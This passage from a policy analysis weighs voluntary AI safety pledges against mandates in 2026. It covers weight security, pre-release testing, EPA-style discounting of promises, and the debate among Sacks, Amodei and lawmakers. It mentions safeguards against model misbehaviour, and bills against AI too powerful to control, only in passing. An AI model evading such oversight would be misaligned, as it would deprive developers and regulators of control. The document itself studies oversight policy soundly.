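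Other companies left their written commitments in place but disputed whether they applied. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable at hacking. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, and the company acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not seem to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that can also act on their own for long periods. Critics disagreed, and no independent body existed to settle the matter before release.

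Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. That same month it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had run further safety tests. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

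A company can also do more than it has promised. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety, and has paused general releases of frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. No pledge had required these steps. A regulator that counted only pledges would have recorded a retreat in February and missed the delay in November. It could not have relied on the delay, though, because Anthropic can end it at any time.

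### Would the two practices pass the certainty test?

The Fish and Wildlife Service counts a planned conservation effort only if it is highly certain that people will carry it out and that it will work. Weight security and testing before release do badly on the criteria that matter most for them:

| Criterion | Weight security | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has the staff, money and authority to do it | Companies rarely disclose this | Developers and CAISI do, but CAISI has no permanent legal standing |
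| The necessary participation is highly likely | Unknown: 16 companies promised it, and 11 published no evidence | Five large US developers agreed; the May announcement did not include Meta, Mistral or any Chinese company |
| There is a schedule | No | Up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees |
| There is a measurable standard of success | None that companies share | A classified one for hacking |
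| Someone monitors and reports | No public reporting | The government sees results, the public mostly does not |

Model weight security fails almost every row of the table. Wang and colleagues point out that the federal officials who obtained the 2023 promises created no way to monitor them. A regulator would need the result of an attempted break-in at each company to change this assessment.

Testing comes closer, and whether it passes depends on how much participation is necessary. The D.C. Circuit accepted coverage of 71 percent of the lizard's Texas habitat as enough, and by that standard agreements with five of the largest developers seem sufficient. But a single developer that skips the tests can release a dangerous model, so the standard should be participation by every developer able to build one. The regulator lacks a list of those developers and a record of what each did when a test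 went badly.

### Discount, cap and backstop

EPA would not let a state claim any credit here, because its policy rules out voluntary measures where a few sources cause most of the problem. Working through the numbers still helps explain why.

Suppose six companies hold AI model weights that a thief could use to cause great harm. Each has a 10 percent chance of losing them in a given year without good security, and a 2 percent chance with it. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 46.9 percent if no company has good security and 11.4 percent if all six do. If all six promise good security, a regulator that took those promises at face value would forecast a cut of 35.4 points. If the regulator applied EPA's 20 percent discount, it would count a cut of 28.4 points and plan for a risk of 18.5 percent.

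That discount allows for almost exactly one of the six companies breaking its promise, which would leave the risk at 18.6 percent. If four broke it, the risk would be 37 percent, twice what the regulator planned for. Four of six is about the share of companies that showed Wang and colleagues no evidence.

Capping the credit for voluntary practices at 6 percent of the remaining gap would prevent that mistake. If the regulator wanted to reduce the risk to 5 percent, the gap would be 41.9 percentage points and the credit at most 2.5, leaving more than 39 points to come from other measures. A state can offset a failed lawnmower scheme with cleaner power stations, but extra security at one AI company does not protect the weights stored at another. The only large cuts available come from binding rules on the same six companies, so the cap amounts to a mandate.

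The backstop is the weakest part of the analogy. EPA allows 18 months to evaluate a measure and up to two more years to replace it with a rule. With four hold-outs, the chance of a theft within those three and a half years is about 80 percent, and a later rule would not recover stolen weights. The industry also releases models too quickly for that schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. A usable backstop would require an inspection before a company received any credit, and a rule already written that took effect as soon as a company failed.

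A backstop works better for pre-release testing in one respect. If a missed danger appears after release, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it, and the Commission can now order corrective measures. These remedies don't work for open-weight models, which anyone may already have copied, or for harm that begins while staff are using a model inside the company.

### Break-even adoption

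The break-even formula uses the number of firms, the mandate's running cost and the net gain from each hold-out that complies because of the mandate. Suppose good security costs each of the six companies $100 million a year, the mandate costs $60 million a year to run, and all six would obey it. Security cuts a company's yearly chance of theft by 8 percentage points, so the gain depends on how much harm one theft would do.

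| Harm from one theft | Harm averted per hold-out each year | Net gain per hold-out | Hold-outs at which the mandate breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $80 million | −$20 million | Never |
| $1.5 billion | $120 million | $20 million | 3 of 6 |
| $5 billion | $400 million | $300 million | Fewer than 1 |

A count of adopters would settle whether a mandate is worthwhile only in the middle row. If the harm is $5 billion, the mandate is worth its cost if even one company lacks good security. At $1 billion, about where SB 53 starts to treat property damage as catastrophic, it is never worth its cost. Nobody knows which row is right, so research on what a thief could do with stolen weights may be more useful to a regulator than a better survey of security. If the harm could be far above $5 billion, the regulator needs to be sure that every company has adopted the practice before it forgoes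 a mandate.

Whether to mandate testing depends on how long the tests take. In the usual formula, a mandate costs little for firms that already comply, but compulsory testing could put them in a queue. Suppose five of the six companies already submit their models, and a queue would cost each of those five $50 million a year in delayed sales. Including the $60 million running cost, the mandate would cost $310 million a year to bring in the one hold-out. If the hold-out has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster that the test would have prevented, the disaster would have to cost more than $31 billion to justify the rule, even before counting the hold-out's own costs. Without the queue, the threshold would be $6 billion.

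### Positions in the debate

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argues for relying on voluntary practice. In a September 2026 post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that they needed no one's permission to slow down, because their companies are the frontier. He argued that they already have reasons to be careful, since they could face huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. Later that month, AI executives met Trump and endorsed industry self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

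Anthropic's November delay supports Sacks's point that a company can slow down by itself. Kaplan's explanation of the February retreat counts against that point, because a company that fears its rivals may not slow down for long. Liability is also a limited deterrent for the worst cases, since a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

Others would require disclosure first. In June 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a federal transparency standard and warned that companies might not stay open voluntarily as the commercial stakes rose (Mint's *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks a 10-year AI regulation freeze is dangerous*). Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has said SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing practices, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best ones. A California State Assembly analysis quotes the International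 AI Safety Report on the dilemma behind this position, which is that early measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act. Disclosure is an easy way to improve the evidence in the meantime.

Gallagher objects that companies write the standards they disclose against, and Anthropic's compliance framework supports this. Gallagher points to accounting as an alternative. A nonprofit body of experts, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules for American company accounts, so no company writes the rules its auditors apply. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the required outcomes and licensed private bodies would work out how to achieve them.

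By November 2026 Amodei had moved from disclosure to mandates. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports, Amodei proposed that Congress require:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent safety tests, with government power to block a model
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's
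- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further.

The tests would include attempts to get past a company's protection of its weights, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to the plan. The results would supply the information missing from every count of weight security. Amodei argues for binding every company because a careful one loses ground if its rivals don't have to be careful too, as Kaplan's remark also implies. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

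Some members of Congress want stricter rules. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants a ban on self-improving AI, along with civil liability and criminal penalties.

In August, before Amodei published this plan, Sacks had attacked his idea of a federal body that would test and approve models before release. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices known for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting that models would wait in line for approval, as new drugs and aircraft do for years, and that China would win. He also expected regulatory capture, in which the leading companies would shape the rules to keep out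 competitors, and he disputes that METR, one of the likely evaluators, is independent of Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, adds that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulator itself honest.

Better design could partly address the worry about capture. SB 53's thresholds spare small companies, and the complaint about METR would be weaker if the government paid for the tests and chose the testers. The queue for tests is harder to judge, because Amodei wants some delay and Sacks counts any delay as a loss. But CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, and if it published how many days each one took, Congress could see whether a 30-day limit is realistic.
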